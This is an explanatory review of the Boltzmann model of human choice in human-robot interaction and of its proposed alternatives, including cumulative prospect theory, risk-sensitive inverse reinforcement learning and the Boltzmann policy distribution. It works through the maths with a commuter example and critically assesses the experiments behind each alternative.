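# Alternatives to the Boltzmann model of human choice from human-robot interaction research

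## The Boltzmann model of human choice and its two uses

The Boltzmann model, also called Boltzmann rationality or noisy rationality, is a mathematical model of how people choose among options. It assumes that a person mostly picks good options but sometimes errs, and that the probability of picking an option grows exponentially with its reward, a numerical score that represents what the person wants. The model is very common in human-robot interaction, the branch of robotics that studies robots working with or near people. Robots can use it to predict what a person will do when the reward is known, or to infer what a person probably wants from what they did. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) points out that both uses require some account of how behaviour depends on intent.

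People depart from the Boltzmann model in systematic ways, and roboticists have proposed several replacements. A replacement that predicts people's choices better is not necessarily better for inferring what they want, and a commute with two possible routes is enough to show this.

### The formula

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write the probability that a person picks option $c$ from a set of options $C$ in a form that simplifies to

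$$P(c) = \frac{\exp(\beta \, r(c))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta \, r(c'))}$$

where $r(c)$ is the reward of the option. The number β is the rationality coefficient, and it sets how strongly the person favours better options. At β = 0 the person chooses at random. As β grows, the best option takes nearly all the probability. With two options, only the gap between their rewards matters: if one is better by 1, the person picks it with probability 0.50 at β = 0, 0.73 at β = 1 and 0.99 at β = 5.

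β has no meaning apart from the scale of the rewards. Multiply every reward by ten, divide β by ten, and every probability stays where it was, so no amount of choice data can separate the two. In practice researchers often just pick a value. Anca Dragan, a roboticist at Berkeley and an author of several of the papers discussed here, labels β a "hacky hyperparameter" in her slides for a talk (Dragan, in *An Optimization-Centric Theory of Mind for Human-Robot Interaction*), a hyperparameter being a setting that the designer fixes before any learning starts.

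The rule comes from mathematical psychology. R. Duncan Luce's choice axiom of 1959 leads to a model in which each option has a positive desirability and its probability is its share of the total. If desirability is the exponential of reward, the result is the formula above with β = 1. Luce had separate, distinct options in mind. Robots mostly have to deal with trajectories, which are sequences of situations and actions, such as a reach for a cup or a drive across town. For these, Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, give the standard version:

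$$P(\tau) \propto \exp\Big(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t)\Big)$$

Here τ is the trajectory, $R(s_t, a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$, and γ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The whole trajectory counts as a single option.

The trajectory version became popular through inverse reinforcement learning, the main family of methods for working out an unknown reward from behaviour. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) modelled how taxi drivers choose routes. They described each route by 22 counts, such as miles of interstate or number of hard left turns, and required the model to reproduce the drivers' average counts. Many probability distributions over routes do that, so they chose the one with the highest entropy, which builds in no preference beyond what the counts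 require. On a road network, that distribution is exponential in reward. Jeon and colleagues derive the single-choice formula in a similar way. They assume only that a person's choices come, on average, within some margin of the best available reward, and take the highest-entropy distribution that fits, which has a lower β when the margin is wider.

### A commuter and two routes

Laidlaw and Dragan illustrate the model with a person who walks to work each day. In a simplified version with two routes, route A has reward 1 and route B, which is shorter, has reward 2. With β = 1, the model gives B a probability of $e^2/(e^1+e^2)$, or 0.73.

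If the commuter takes A four days in a row, the Boltzmann model with known rewards still gives B a probability of 0.73 on day five. The four choices of A had a joint probability of about half a percent, but they don't change the prediction because the model treats each day's choice as independent. The same holds within a long trajectory. Laidlaw and Dragan show that the trajectory formula amounts to one fixed policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in every situation. Given the current situation, the person's earlier actions therefore provide no further information about the next action.

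Adjusting β does not fix the prediction. The value that best fits four days of choosing A is zero, which gives each route a probability of one half, and no positive value makes the worse route more likely than the better one. Dragan's slides nevertheless propose estimating β from behaviour and treating a low estimate as a warning that the model fits this person badly. This makes the robot more cautious, but it still doesn't predict that the commuter will take A again.

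All this was prediction with a known reward. Now let the reward be unknown. Say the robot considers two possibilities equally likely at the start: B is better by 1, or A is better by 1. It updates by Bayes' rule, multiplying the prior probability of each candidate reward by the probability that the candidate gives to the observed choices:

$$P(r \mid c_1, \dots, c_n) \propto P(r) \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(c_i \mid r)$$

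The commuter is $e$ times more likely to choose route A on a given day if A is the better route than if it is the worse one. After the commuter has chosen A for four days, the odds that A is better are $e^4$, or about 55 to 1, so the robot concludes by reward inference that it can be 98% sure the commuter prefers A. It then predicts that the commuter will choose A on day five with probability 0.72.

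But the commuter may take A out of habit and prefer the shorter walk. In that case, the second robot predicts day five far better than the first but infers the opposite of what the person wants. Nobody will notice the error as long as the robot only has to predict the next day's route. However, if it has attributed the choice of A to a liking for distance, it will choose a long route when asked to plan a walk in a city it has not seen. This problem is called misspecification, a mismatch between the human model that a method assumes and how the person actually behaves.

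β matters more in the second job than in the first, because it also sets how much each observation counts as evidence. At β = 0.1 the same four days leave the robot only 60% sure that A is better. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) builds on this property. Its subject is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a language model on people's choices between pairs of its answers. The Boltzmann model is the standard account of those choices too, usually with one fixed β, and the paper's proposal is to alter β so that less trustworthy comparisons weigh less.

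Current work approaches prediction differently. *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (2026) describes a robot that shares control of a manipulator with a human operator and estimates, as they work, how irrationally the operator behaves. The method assumes that the robot knows the operator's task and intention and that neither changes, so the robot does not have to infer what the person wants. This is reasonable for a robot helping with one agreed job.

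### Why roboticists keep using it

Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, attribute the Boltzmann model's popularity in robotics to its simplicity. The model is also flexible. Jeon and colleagues show that one formula covers a demonstration (a choice among all possible trajectories), a comparison (a choice between two), a physical push that corrects a robot arm, and the decision to switch a robot off (chosen instead of letting it continue). Each can therefore serve as evidence about the same reward.

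The more serious reason is that the model reduces the amount of data a robot needs. A robot that assumes nothing about people has to consider every possible policy. If it assumes that people roughly maximise a reward, it only has to find the reward, which is often a handful of weights. In the taxi study, for example, Ziebart and colleagues fitted their weights on a fifth of the usable trips and tested them on the other 7,403. Given a trip's start and end, the model picked a route that shared 79% of its distance, on average, with the one the driver took, compared with 72% for a rule that always chose the fastest route.

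Rewards also tend to carry over to new settings. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) makes the usual argument that a slight change in the environment, such as more noise in how actions turn out, can make a copied policy useless, while the reward behind it still applies. In *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI*, Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019) tested a version of this claim in a driving simulator, where a robot car had to merge in front of a simulated human driver. One robot assumed that the driver exactly maximised a reward with unknown weights, without Boltzmann noise. Another used a neural network to predict the driver's actions directly. The second robot needed roughly ten times as much data to match the first, and did so only when the researchers supplied examples of the ideal merge. When they altered the driver's behaviour after training, the reward-based robot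 generally coped better. However, the study included no real human drivers, and some of the reward-based robot's advantage was luck, because its wrong predictions happened to compensate for its short planning horizon.

*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) defends the model by deriving it from axioms, two of which matter most. First, the ratio between the probabilities of two actions should depend only on the gap between their values, regardless of what other actions are available, a condition known as independence of irrelevant alternatives. Second, a better action should always be more probable than a worse one. With three actions, the value gap between the first and third is the sum of the two intermediate gaps, and the probability ratio is the product of the two intermediate ratios. The function from gaps to ratios must therefore turn sums into products, and any increasing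 function that does this is an exponential. Similar conditions on the value of having a set of options yield the equations that many reinforcement learning algorithms already use.

This result gives only limited support to the model as a description of people. Pitis presents the axioms as rules for what an artificial agent should do, and contrasts this with Luce, who was trying to model human choice. The argument also needs at least three options. With two, any increasing function of the gap satisfies the first axiom, so neither the commuter's choice nor the pairwise comparisons in RLHF has to follow the exponential rule. Pitis also says the first axiom fails when some options are near-duplicates. If a language model has eleven equally good replies and ten are paraphrases of each other, the Boltzmann rule gives the paraphrases 91% of the probability.

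### How people break it

As in the commuter example, people repeat the same error, but the Boltzmann model treats errors as independent. Laidlaw and Dragan call this repetition systematic suboptimality. Their replacement, the Boltzmann policy distribution (BPD), applies the exponential rule to whole policies, so four days of taking A are evidence that the person's policy is to take A.

People also distort risks. Kwon and colleagues give the example of a choice between a sure $100 and an 80% chance of $130. The gamble is worth $104 on average, so if reward is money, the Boltzmann model predicts that people will choose the sure $100 less than half the time for any positive β. But most people choose it. Kwon and colleagues therefore replace expected reward with cumulative prospect theory (CPT), a model from behavioural economics in which people misjudge both the sizes of outcomes and their probabilities.

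People also treat similar options as one. Suppose the commuter can walk route A on either side of the street, at the same reward. The Boltzmann model then counts two options instead of one, so the probability of B drops from 0.73 to 0.58. Bobu and colleagues argue that this situation is normal in robotics, since an arm's movement or a walker's path has a continuum of near-copies and some paths have more of them than others. Their correction, LESS, lowers the probability of a trajectory according to how many similar ones surround it.

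Dragan's slides add several more ways people depart from the model. For example, they may still be learning, be unable to plan far enough ahead, or have a wrong idea of how the world responds to their actions. A researcher can also give up on rewards and train a data-driven human model, which learns to predict actions from recordings of what people did, instead of correcting the Boltzmann model one bias at a time. A data-driven model can pick up any error that shows in the recordings, but it does not by itself identify what the person wanted.

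### What reliable inference requires

From here on, "reliable inference" means recovering real people's true reward accurately enough to act on it in new situations.

Human behaviour is not enough to recover the exact numbers in a reward. The reward's scale cannot be determined because it trades off against β. Ziebart and colleagues also call recovering the exact reward weights an ill-posed problem, because many sets of weights, including all zeros, make the same behaviour optimal. Their taxi results show that the fitted weights predicted routes, but not whether those weights reflected what the drivers cared about. It is more sensible to judge an inferred reward by what happens when a machine acts on it. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines this standard precisely for a set of environments that respond to actions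 in different ways. An inferred reward is ε-transferable to that set if, in every environment, the behaviour that is optimal for the inferred reward falls short of the best possible by at most ε, measured by the true reward.

One environment may not provide enough information to meet such a standard. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier work shows rewards can transfer if the demonstrations come from environments that differ enough. Its method chooses which environments to collect demonstrations in, because experts' time is expensive.

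The hardest parts of the definition to apply are "true" and "real people". In a simulation, the researcher writes the reward and can check the inferred reward against it, but a real person's reward isn't recorded anywhere. Bobu and colleagues faced this problem when they asked volunteers to choose short paths around an obstacle on a grid. They could not assume the volunteers cared only about path length, since someone might simply like passing on the left or keeping well clear of the obstacle. Laidlaw and Dragan avoided the problem by testing the BPD on a task whose reward they knew. They say only that they are "hopeful" about using it to infer rewards.

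## Experiments on risky choices: prospect theory in place of expected reward

When two options differ by Δ in expected reward, the Boltzmann model gives the worse one a probability of

$$P(\text{worse}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(\beta \Delta)}$$

The Boltzmann model's probability of choosing a sure $100 over an 80% chance of $130 is one half at β = 0 and shrinks as β grows, so the model cannot predict that most people will take the sure $100. Kwon and colleagues kept the exponential rule but replaced its expected rewards with overall values from cumulative prospect theory (CPT), in the version that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992.

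### Distorted rewards and distorted probabilities

The model first passes the reward R of each possible outcome through a value curve:

$$v(R) = \begin{cases} R^{a} & \text{if } R \ge 0 \\ -\lambda(-R)^{b} & \text{if } R < 0 \end{cases}$$

The exponents a and b lie between 0 and 1. Values below 1 flatten the curve for large amounts, so the step from 100 to 110 counts for less than the step from 10 to 20. λ scales losses. A value above 1 means the person is loss-averse and minds losing 10 more than they enjoy gaining 10.

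Probabilities go through a second curve:

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{g}}{\left(p^{g} + (1-p)^{g}\right)^{1/g}}$$

The exponent g can differ between gains and losses. When it is below 1, small probabilities get too much weight and large ones too little. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists the values that Tversky and Kahneman reported: 0.88 for both a and b, 2.25 for λ, and a g of 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. When g is 0.61, a 5% chance counts as 13% and an 80% chance as 61%.

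The theory is "cumulative" because the curve applies to running totals of probability. For gains, the best outcome gets the weight $w(p_1)$, the next best gets $w(p_1+p_2) - w(p_1)$, and so on. Losses are weighted the same way, starting from the worst. Kwon and colleagues rescale the weights so that they sum to 1, multiply each by the value of its outcome, and add the results. The exponential rule uses this distorted total in place of the Boltzmann model's expected reward.

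With Tversky and Kahneman's parameter values, the sure $100 has a value of 57.5. The $130 has a value of 72.5, but its 80% chance is weighted as only 61%, so the gamble is worth 44.0, and the model correctly predicts that people choose the sure $100. CPT reduces to the Boltzmann model when λ and all the exponents equal 1. It has six parameters to fit (a, b, λ, two values of g, and β), while the Boltzmann model has one.

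### Four studies

Kwon and colleagues first surveyed 30 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Participants imagined approaching a yellow light while returning a rental car. If they ran a red light, they would get a $500 ticket. If they stopped, they would return the car late and pay a different fine. The light had a 5% or 95% chance of turning red. The researchers sometimes stated this chance, sometimes conveyed it through a record of earlier cars (19 of 380 had met a red light), and sometimes withheld it. People answered either within 8 seconds or without a time limit.

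Most people stopped in every condition, although at 5% accelerating had the higher expected reward. The researchers compared the models using the logarithm of KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Lower values are better. CPT averaged -5.7 and the Boltzmann model -3.3. CPT's advantage came from the 5% condition. At 95%, where most people chose the option with the higher expected reward, the models scored about the same. In control questions with a wide gap between the expected rewards, people picked the better option in 93% of trials, so the choice of model matters mostly when the options are close.

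Another survey asked 50 people which of two towers they would build from cups with a robot's help. A stable tower would earn 20 points for certain. An unstable one would earn 105 points if it stayed up, but it collapsed 80% of the time, so it was worth 21 points on average. Participants learned the risk from videos, in which one of five unstable towers stayed up. According to Kwon and colleagues, 84% chose the stable tower. CPT scored -8.7 and the Boltzmann model -1.3.

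Ten people at Stanford then built the towers with a real robot arm. After ten practice rounds, each built one tower with a robot that used CPT and one with a robot that used the Boltzmann model. They chose the stable tower in 75% of trials, but the Boltzmann robot predicted the unstable one and reached for cups the participants wanted. People finished faster with the CPT robot, and its arm travelled a shorter distance. Kwon and colleagues report both differences as significant at the 5% level, but the t value for distance, 2.24, falls just short of the usual two-sided threshold of 2.26 for ten people.

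In the last study, reported in the paper's appendix, 17 people played two maze games with the rewards printed on the squares. Each game's maze had two versions, with the same walls but some very different rewards. Players knew they had a 95% chance of being in one version and a 5% chance of being in the other. The researchers fitted both models to each person's moves in one game and tested them on the person's moves in the other. CPT gave the test moves a higher likelihood overall, and the difference was significant at the 5% level.

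### What the scores measure

The maze study is the best evidence of the four because it tested predictions. In the driving and cup surveys, the researchers fitted each model to a group's choices and then scored it on those same choices.

This makes the cup result close to automatic. The data amount to one number, the 84% of people who chose the stable tower, and a model with six adjustable numbers can match it, as can a rule that always predicts 84%. The Boltzmann model's score was just as predictable. The closest it can get is a prediction of 50%, which has a KL divergence of 0.25 from the real split. The logarithm of that is about -1.4, almost exactly the score that Kwon and colleagues report. Once a clear majority picks the option with the lower expected reward, CPT is bound to fit better than the Boltzmann model, whether or not CPT's curves describe how people think.

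The significance tests for these surveys don't add much. The researchers fitted the models with a random sampler, which returned 30 settings of the parameters, and scored each setting separately. The t-test for the online cup survey has 29 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of draws. A test that counted the 50 participants would have 49. Running the sampler for longer would make the p-value smaller without anyone answering another question. (The tests in the robot-arm study do count people.)

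In the driving survey, the fitted curves also differed between the two risk levels. According to these curves, drivers exaggerate the danger at 5% and judge it about right at 95%. If CPT captures a stable bias, one set of curves should fit the choices at both levels.

A harder test is to fix the parameters in advance. With Tversky and Kahneman's values, the 105 points have a value of 60.1 and the 20% chance of getting them counts as 26%, so the risky tower scores about 15.7 and the safe tower 14.0. The textbook version of CPT therefore predicts the wrong tower, because its weighting curve inflates a probability as small as 20%. Predicting the right one requires lowering the exponent a below about 0.81, raising g above about 0.85, or combining smaller changes to both. We can't tell from the 84% which of these changes is correct.

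The textbook values do better on one choice in the maze, where 12 of the 17 players chose a 5% chance of 25 points over a sure 2 points, though the gamble was worth only 1.25 on average. Taken on its own, the gamble scores 2.2 under CPT and the sure option 1.8. At another point, 15 of the 17 gave up some expected reward to avoid a 5% chance of a large loss, which loss aversion also predicts. The theory can therefore predict some choices without being fitted to data, but a robot that needs to know which cup its partner will grab would still have to learn the parameters from data.

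### From risky choices back to rewards

In all four studies, the researchers already had numbers for the rewards. Kwon and colleagues say that their robot must know both the rewards and the probabilities. This requirement is fine for prediction, but reward inference starts without the rewards, and CPT then has a problem that more choices of the same kind cannot solve.

An outcome affects choices only through its distorted value, $v(R)$. Two people who judge probabilities correctly might both choose a sure $100 over a 50% chance of $250. One wants as much money as possible on average but perceives each amount as its square root. The other perceives amounts accurately but values money only in proportion to its square root. Both compare 10 for the sure $100 with 7.9 for the gamble, and they will make the same choices in every gamble over gains. A robot acting for them should take the gamble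 for the first person and the sure $100 for the second, but it cannot tell from any record of their choices which person it is dealing with.

The weighting of probabilities is easier to recover. Suppose a person repeatedly chooses between a fixed sure amount and a gamble with fixed prizes, and only the chance p of the better prize varies. Let $L(p)$ be the log-odds of taking the gamble. Under the exponential rule, $L(p)$ rises in a straight line with $w(p)$, and $w$ is 0 at p = 0 and 1 at p = 1. Therefore

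$$w(p) = \frac{L(p) - L(0)}{L(1) - L(0)}$$

The rewards, the value curve and β all cancel. But this requires people to make some errors even when the outcome is certain, since otherwise the log-odds are infinite. It also requires enough choices to estimate the log-odds.

A pilot study by Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), *Prospect Theory in Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, shows how hard it is to fit cumulative prospect theory (CPT) to people's choices. Ten people moved a robot's handle to a target while the robot either helped or pushed sideways, with the chance of a push ranging from 10% to 90%. Before each trial, participants chose to relax or to brace against a push. Five of them braced largely regardless of the probability, so their choices gave little information about how they weighted it. The weighting parameters changed a lot with the starting values used for fitting, and an ordinary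 logistic regression, with no theory of risk, fitted the choices about as well as CPT.

The direction of the bias also varies across the published fits. A 10% chance counts for less than 10% in six people and for more in four, whereas the textbook curve always inflates it. Lin and colleagues also set the value of success and the pain of failure to 1 each. They had to make some assumption about these values because their formula uses only the sum, so data from this task can't separate them.

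Risk aversion may not be an error. Kwon and colleagues call the stable tower "suboptimal", which is true if people want only points. But choosing it gives up one point on average to avoid an 80% chance of getting nothing, and many people would defend that trade after thinking it over. One of Lin and colleagues' participants explained, "I trust myself more than the robot, so I always compensate in advance", which sounds more like a considered policy than a slip. CPT can't determine whether a robot should treat risk aversion as a mistake, but a robot that does will take gambles on people's behalf that they would refuse.

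### Inferring risk attitude and costs together

Another line of work treats a person's attitude to risk as one more thing to infer. In 2017, Majumdar, Singh and colleagues, in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models*, proposed a method that estimates both this attitude and the person's costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. They assume that a person evaluates an uncertain cost Z as

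$$\rho(Z) = \max_{q \in \mathcal{P}} \mathbb{E}_q[Z]$$

Here $\mathcal{P}$ is a set of probability distributions over what might happen, and the person plans for whichever distribution in the set gives the highest expected cost. If the set contains only the true distribution, the person is risk-neutral. If it contains every possible distribution, the person always prepares for the worst case.

When the costs are known, the method starts with every distribution and assumes that the person judged each observed action to be the best one available. This sets an upper bound on how costly the person thought the action was, and the method discards any distribution under which the action's expected cost exceeds that bound.

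Majumdar and colleagues tested the approach on a game in which ten people used a joystick to follow an erratic car as closely as they could. Every two seconds, the car ahead picked a new speed or direction at random. After each change, nothing was uncertain until the next one, so the researchers estimated each driver's costs from these stretches alone. They then estimated each driver's attitude to risk from what the driver did before each change. This separates costs from attitude to risk more cleanly than fitting both at once. On a separate minute of driving, the method predicted following distance better than a risk-neutral version for eight of the ten drivers. For one of the other two, its error was twice as large.

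The formula for ρ avoids the trade-off between reward and value curve by assumption, since doubling every cost must double ρ, and this rules out a curve that flattens large amounts. If a driver does perceive large costs that way, the method will attribute the flattening to the costs themselves. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017), an extended version of the same work, defends this and the formula's other properties as conditions that a rational assessment of risk should meet. It treats its risk-averse driver as having an unusual preference, whereas Kwon and colleagues treat such a driver as making a mistake.

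The extended version moved the test to a commercial driving simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Ten people again followed an erratic car, which accelerated, braked, changed lanes or did nothing every 1.5 seconds. The researchers used an exponential rule to allow for errors, fitted costs and risk attitude together on one minute of driving, and tested on the next minute. The model predicted following distance better than the risk-neutral model for all ten drivers, by between 2.6% and 22.0%. The most cautious driver behaved as though the car ahead had between a 50% and 85% chance of braking, when the real chance was 30%.

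The method's assumption about risk greatly changed what one driver seemed to care about. In the costs inferred from the same minute of driving, the risk-sensitive version put a weight of 0.64 on not falling behind and 0.07 on not getting too close, while the risk-neutral version put these weights at 0.23 and 0.19. The risk-sensitive version's better predictions are some reason to prefer its weights, but nobody knows this driver's true weights, and Singh and colleagues did not test whether either set would work in a different driving task. They compared inferred weights with known ones only in an artificial example, where the simulated person followed the method's assumptions exactly and the estimates clustered near the true weights.

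Tung and colleagues recently applied CPT itself to reward inference. Their simulated users compared pairs of actions by a robot moving among pedestrians, where collisions are rare but serious. One learner assumed that users weigh outcomes by their true probabilities, while a CPT learner estimated the reward weights and the CPT parameters together. The CPT learner chose better actions in new scenes when the simulated users followed CPT, and this advantage remained with more data. When the users followed expected reward, it did worse than the other learner because its extra parameters only slowed learning. Both learners were scored on the quality of their chosen actions, which does not directly show how close their estimated reward weights were to the true ones.

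A robot would therefore benefit from knowing what kind of person it is working with. In *Risk-Sensitive Theory of Mind*, Smith and Zhang (2025) describe an agent that infers its partner's attitude to risk during the interaction. It coordinated better than an agent that assumed a rational partner. The partners in this study were simulated too, and Tung and colleagues leave tests with real people to future work.

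## Predicting long sequences of actions: the Boltzmann policy distribution and models learned from data

Cumulative prospect theory changes the model of how a person values a single risky choice. But people who cook, drive or build make hundreds of small choices in a row, and they tend to repeat their errors. As the commuter example showed, when the reward is fixed, the Boltzmann model's predictions stay the same however often a person repeats an error. Laidlaw and Dragan's Boltzmann policy distribution (BPD) keeps the reward and the exponential rule but applies the rule to whole policies. Data-driven human models use no reward and are trained on recordings of what people did.

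### From trajectories to policies

The Boltzmann model's trajectory formula amounts to a single policy for everyone with the same reward. The BPD instead assumes that each person has a policy π of their own, and that better policies are exponentially more likely:

$$p(\pi) \propto \exp\big(\beta J(\pi)\big), \qquad J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

$J(\pi)$ is the policy's expected return, the total discounted reward it earns on average. Since the person sticks to one policy, every action is evidence about which policy it is. The robot updates by Bayes' rule and averages over the policies that remain plausible:

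$$P(a_t \mid h_t, s_t) = \int \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, p(\pi \mid h_t)\, d\pi$$

where $s_t$ is the current situation and $h_t$ stands for the earlier situations and actions.

The exponential only reweights policies, so the model also needs a base distribution for how common each policy would be if reward didn't matter. Laidlaw and Dragan draw the action probabilities in each situation from a Dirichlet distribution with one parameter, α. Most policies nearly always take the same action in a given situation when α is small, and choose more randomly among actions when α is large.

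Take a person who repeatedly walks around an obstacle and can pass it on the left or the right at the same reward. Expected return doesn't depend on the side, so only the base distribution matters, and after n passes on the right the probability of another is

$$\frac{n + \alpha}{n + 2\alpha}$$

With α = 0.2, the value that Laidlaw and Dragan used in most of their experiments, the prediction rises from 0.50 to 0.86 after one pass and 0.92 after two. With α = 1, it rises only to 0.67 and 0.75. As α grows without limit, the prediction stays at 0.50, as in the Boltzmann model.

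If one side is longer, the BPD gives a lower prior probability to policies that usually go that way, because the habit lowers the return each time the person repeats it. The BPD therefore handles small persistent errors better than large ones. Laidlaw and Dragan accept that both models may fail for someone who is far from optimal.

### Computing the distribution

A policy contains a probability for every action in every situation, so it is impossible to list and weigh every policy. Laidlaw and Dragan approximate the BPD with a neural network that takes in the current situation and a vector of random numbers, and outputs action probabilities. Each random vector gives a different policy. Two random numbers were enough in a small grid world where an agent fetches apples from a tree behind an obstacle. After training, one number controlled the agent's route to the tree and the other its route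 back. For the cooking game described below, the vector had 1,000 numbers.

Training brings the network's distribution over policies, q, as close as possible to the BPD in KL divergence. This is the same as maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi \sim q}\big[\beta J(\pi)\big] + \mathcal{H}(q)$$

The first term rewards policies with a high return, and standard reinforcement learning can improve it. The second is the entropy of q, a measure of how diverse the policies are. Without it, the network would produce the same best policy for every value of the random vector.

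Entropy is very hard to compute for a distribution over policies. However, it equals a constant minus the KL divergence between q and the base distribution, and a second network can estimate that divergence. This second network, the discriminator, learns to give high scores to policies from q and low scores to policies from the base distribution. The score $d(\pi)$ that does this best is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, and its average over policies from q is exactly the KL divergence. The first network can therefore maximise

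$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi \sim q}\big[\beta J(\pi) - d(\pi)\big]$$

In practice, the discriminator receives only ten situations and actions from each policy because training became unstable with more, so the estimate of diversity is rough.

To predict human actions, Laidlaw and Dragan sampled 50,000 policies from the trained network and ran each in the game. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the next action in these runs from the current situation and everything before it. The transformer learns to adapt to a player without explicitly computing which policies remain plausible. An alternative method that explicitly estimated which random vectors were plausible predicted human play less well.

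None of this training uses human data. It does require the reward and a simulator of the task.

### Tests in a cooking game

Laidlaw and Dragan tested the BPD on three layouts of Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. They used recordings of human pairs from an earlier study by Carroll and colleagues, in which each episode lasted about three minutes. At each step, every model predicted the player's next action. They scored the predictions by cross-entropy, which is lower when a model assigns higher probability to the actions people took.

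Neither the Boltzmann model nor a policy trained to play optimally with a copy of itself did better than random guessing on any layout. The BPD did nearly as well as a behaviour cloning model trained on separate recordings of people playing the game.

This result is less impressive than it looks, because most of the recorded actions were "stay", meaning the player did nothing. A model can score well by predicting that people will stand still. Laidlaw and Dragan showed this by training a transformer on random policies from the base distribution, without the reward. Its cross-entropy was comparable to that of the BPD and behaviour cloning, though the transformer contained no information about cooking.

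When the "stay" actions were removed, the transformer trained on random policies predicted badly and the Boltzmann model improved, but the BPD and behaviour cloning still predicted better than both. This comparison is better evidence for the BPD than the main one, because it shows that knowing the reward helps and that the BPD uses the reward better than the Boltzmann model does. On the remaining actions, the BPD's most likely action was correct slightly less often than behaviour cloning's.

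The comparison may also have understated how well the Boltzmann model can predict people. Laidlaw and Dragan set β to 10 for both models because lower values led to almost no soup, not because 10 fitted human players. At β = 0 the Boltzmann model predicts actions at random, so fitting β to people could only have helped it on the data used for fitting, though nobody knows how much of the gap would have remained.

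Laidlaw and Dragan also trained robot players to work with each human model. Robots trained with the BPD outscored those trained with the Boltzmann model on all three layouts, but their partner was a simulated player trained to imitate recorded human play. Letting a robot remember its partner's earlier actions made little difference. This is surprising, because adapting to a particular person is the main advantage of the BPD. They suggest that policies with memory may be hard to train.

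### The reward was given

The BPD was given the reward in all of these tests. Laidlaw and Dragan argue that if the Boltzmann model can't explain behaviour when the reward is known, it can't recover the correct reward from behaviour. They conclude that a model that predicts better should also infer rewards better. Their first claim is too strong, because reward inference compares candidate rewards, and a model can predict badly under all of them and still rank the right one first. For example, if players often stand still for reasons unrelated to their goal, this may lower every candidate's score about equally. Their conclusion is a hypothesis, which they leave to future work.

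We found no later studies that use the BPD to infer rewards. The closest is Lerner's *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024), which lets β vary with the situation, so that a person can be skilled in one part of a task and clumsy in another. Lerner planned to compare this model with the BPD on predicting actions and to use it to infer goals, but did not run those experiments. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2024) infers rewards from flawed behaviour by assuming that each demonstrator follows a Boltzmann-type policy based on a distorted version of the true reward. *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (2026) uses a Boltzmann distribution over whole policies, but to plan an agent's own actions, not to infer rewards.

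The amount of computation the BPD requires may be one obstacle. Laidlaw and Dragan trained their networks for a single reward, so comparing many candidate rewards would mean repeating the training for each one or building a network that takes the reward as an input.

### Learning from recordings instead

Behaviour cloning avoids this procedure by training a network to copy recorded human actions. If people often stand still, the network learns that too. But it needs recordings from the task at hand. Laidlaw and Dragan tried a version that started with no recordings and learned only from the player it was watching. It generally predicted worse than the BPD, so knowing the reward is useful when a robot faces a new task without recordings.

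Recordings of people can lack the reactions a robot needs to predict, as driving simulations by Swamy and colleagues show. The robot car could merge only if the simulated driver made room, but both the reward-based model and the learned model started with recordings of the driver alone on the road. The reward-based model included a preference for avoiding collisions, so it predicted before any further training that the driver would slow down. The learned model had no examples of a driver reacting to another car, and the robot using it waited for the driver to pass. Collecting more data while driving didn't help, because the robot never tried to merge and so never recorded a driver making room.

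Swamy and colleagues then built eight drivers who broke the reward-based model's assumptions, including one with blind spots and one who panicked when another car came close. When the driver was aggressive and wanted to stay ahead of the robot, the robot earned more reward with the reward-based model than with the learned model. The reward-based model wrongly predicted that this driver would slow down, so the robot merged. With a correct prediction, the robot would have judged the merge not worth making, because it planned only five steps ahead. In an earlier version of the study, the robot approached from behind and tried to get the driver to move out of its lane. The researchers changed that task because most wrong predictions still led to the right plan.

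The reward-based model transferred better to new drivers, in some cases because the altered drivers were slower than the original, which made merging easier. Swamy and colleagues expect learned models to generally outperform reward-based models once they have enough of the right data.

Newer work confirms that a more accurate model of human behaviour is not always more useful. In *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots with eight models of highway drivers and six models of a person handing over an object. They compared how closely each model resembled recorded human behaviour with how well the robot trained with it performed when tested with the full range of models, refitted to separate recordings.

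The study measured how closely models resembled people in several ways, including KL divergence averaged over features such as speed and acceleration. On the highway, the closest match by KL divergence was a behaviour-cloned driver with a crash rate of 63%, and the robot trained with it performed best or very nearly best. In the handover task, the closest match by KL divergence produced the worst robot. None of the other measures consistently predicted which models would be good training partners either. But the robots were never tested with real people, and the highway tests included two drivers that accelerated at random, so the study doesn't settle which models are most useful in practice.

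### Why predicted actions do not reveal a reward

As in the commuter example, even perfect predictions of a person's actions would not reveal why the person took them. If an Overcooked player always carries onions the long way around the counter, the recordings are the same whether the player likes that route, takes it out of habit or hasn't noticed the shortcut.

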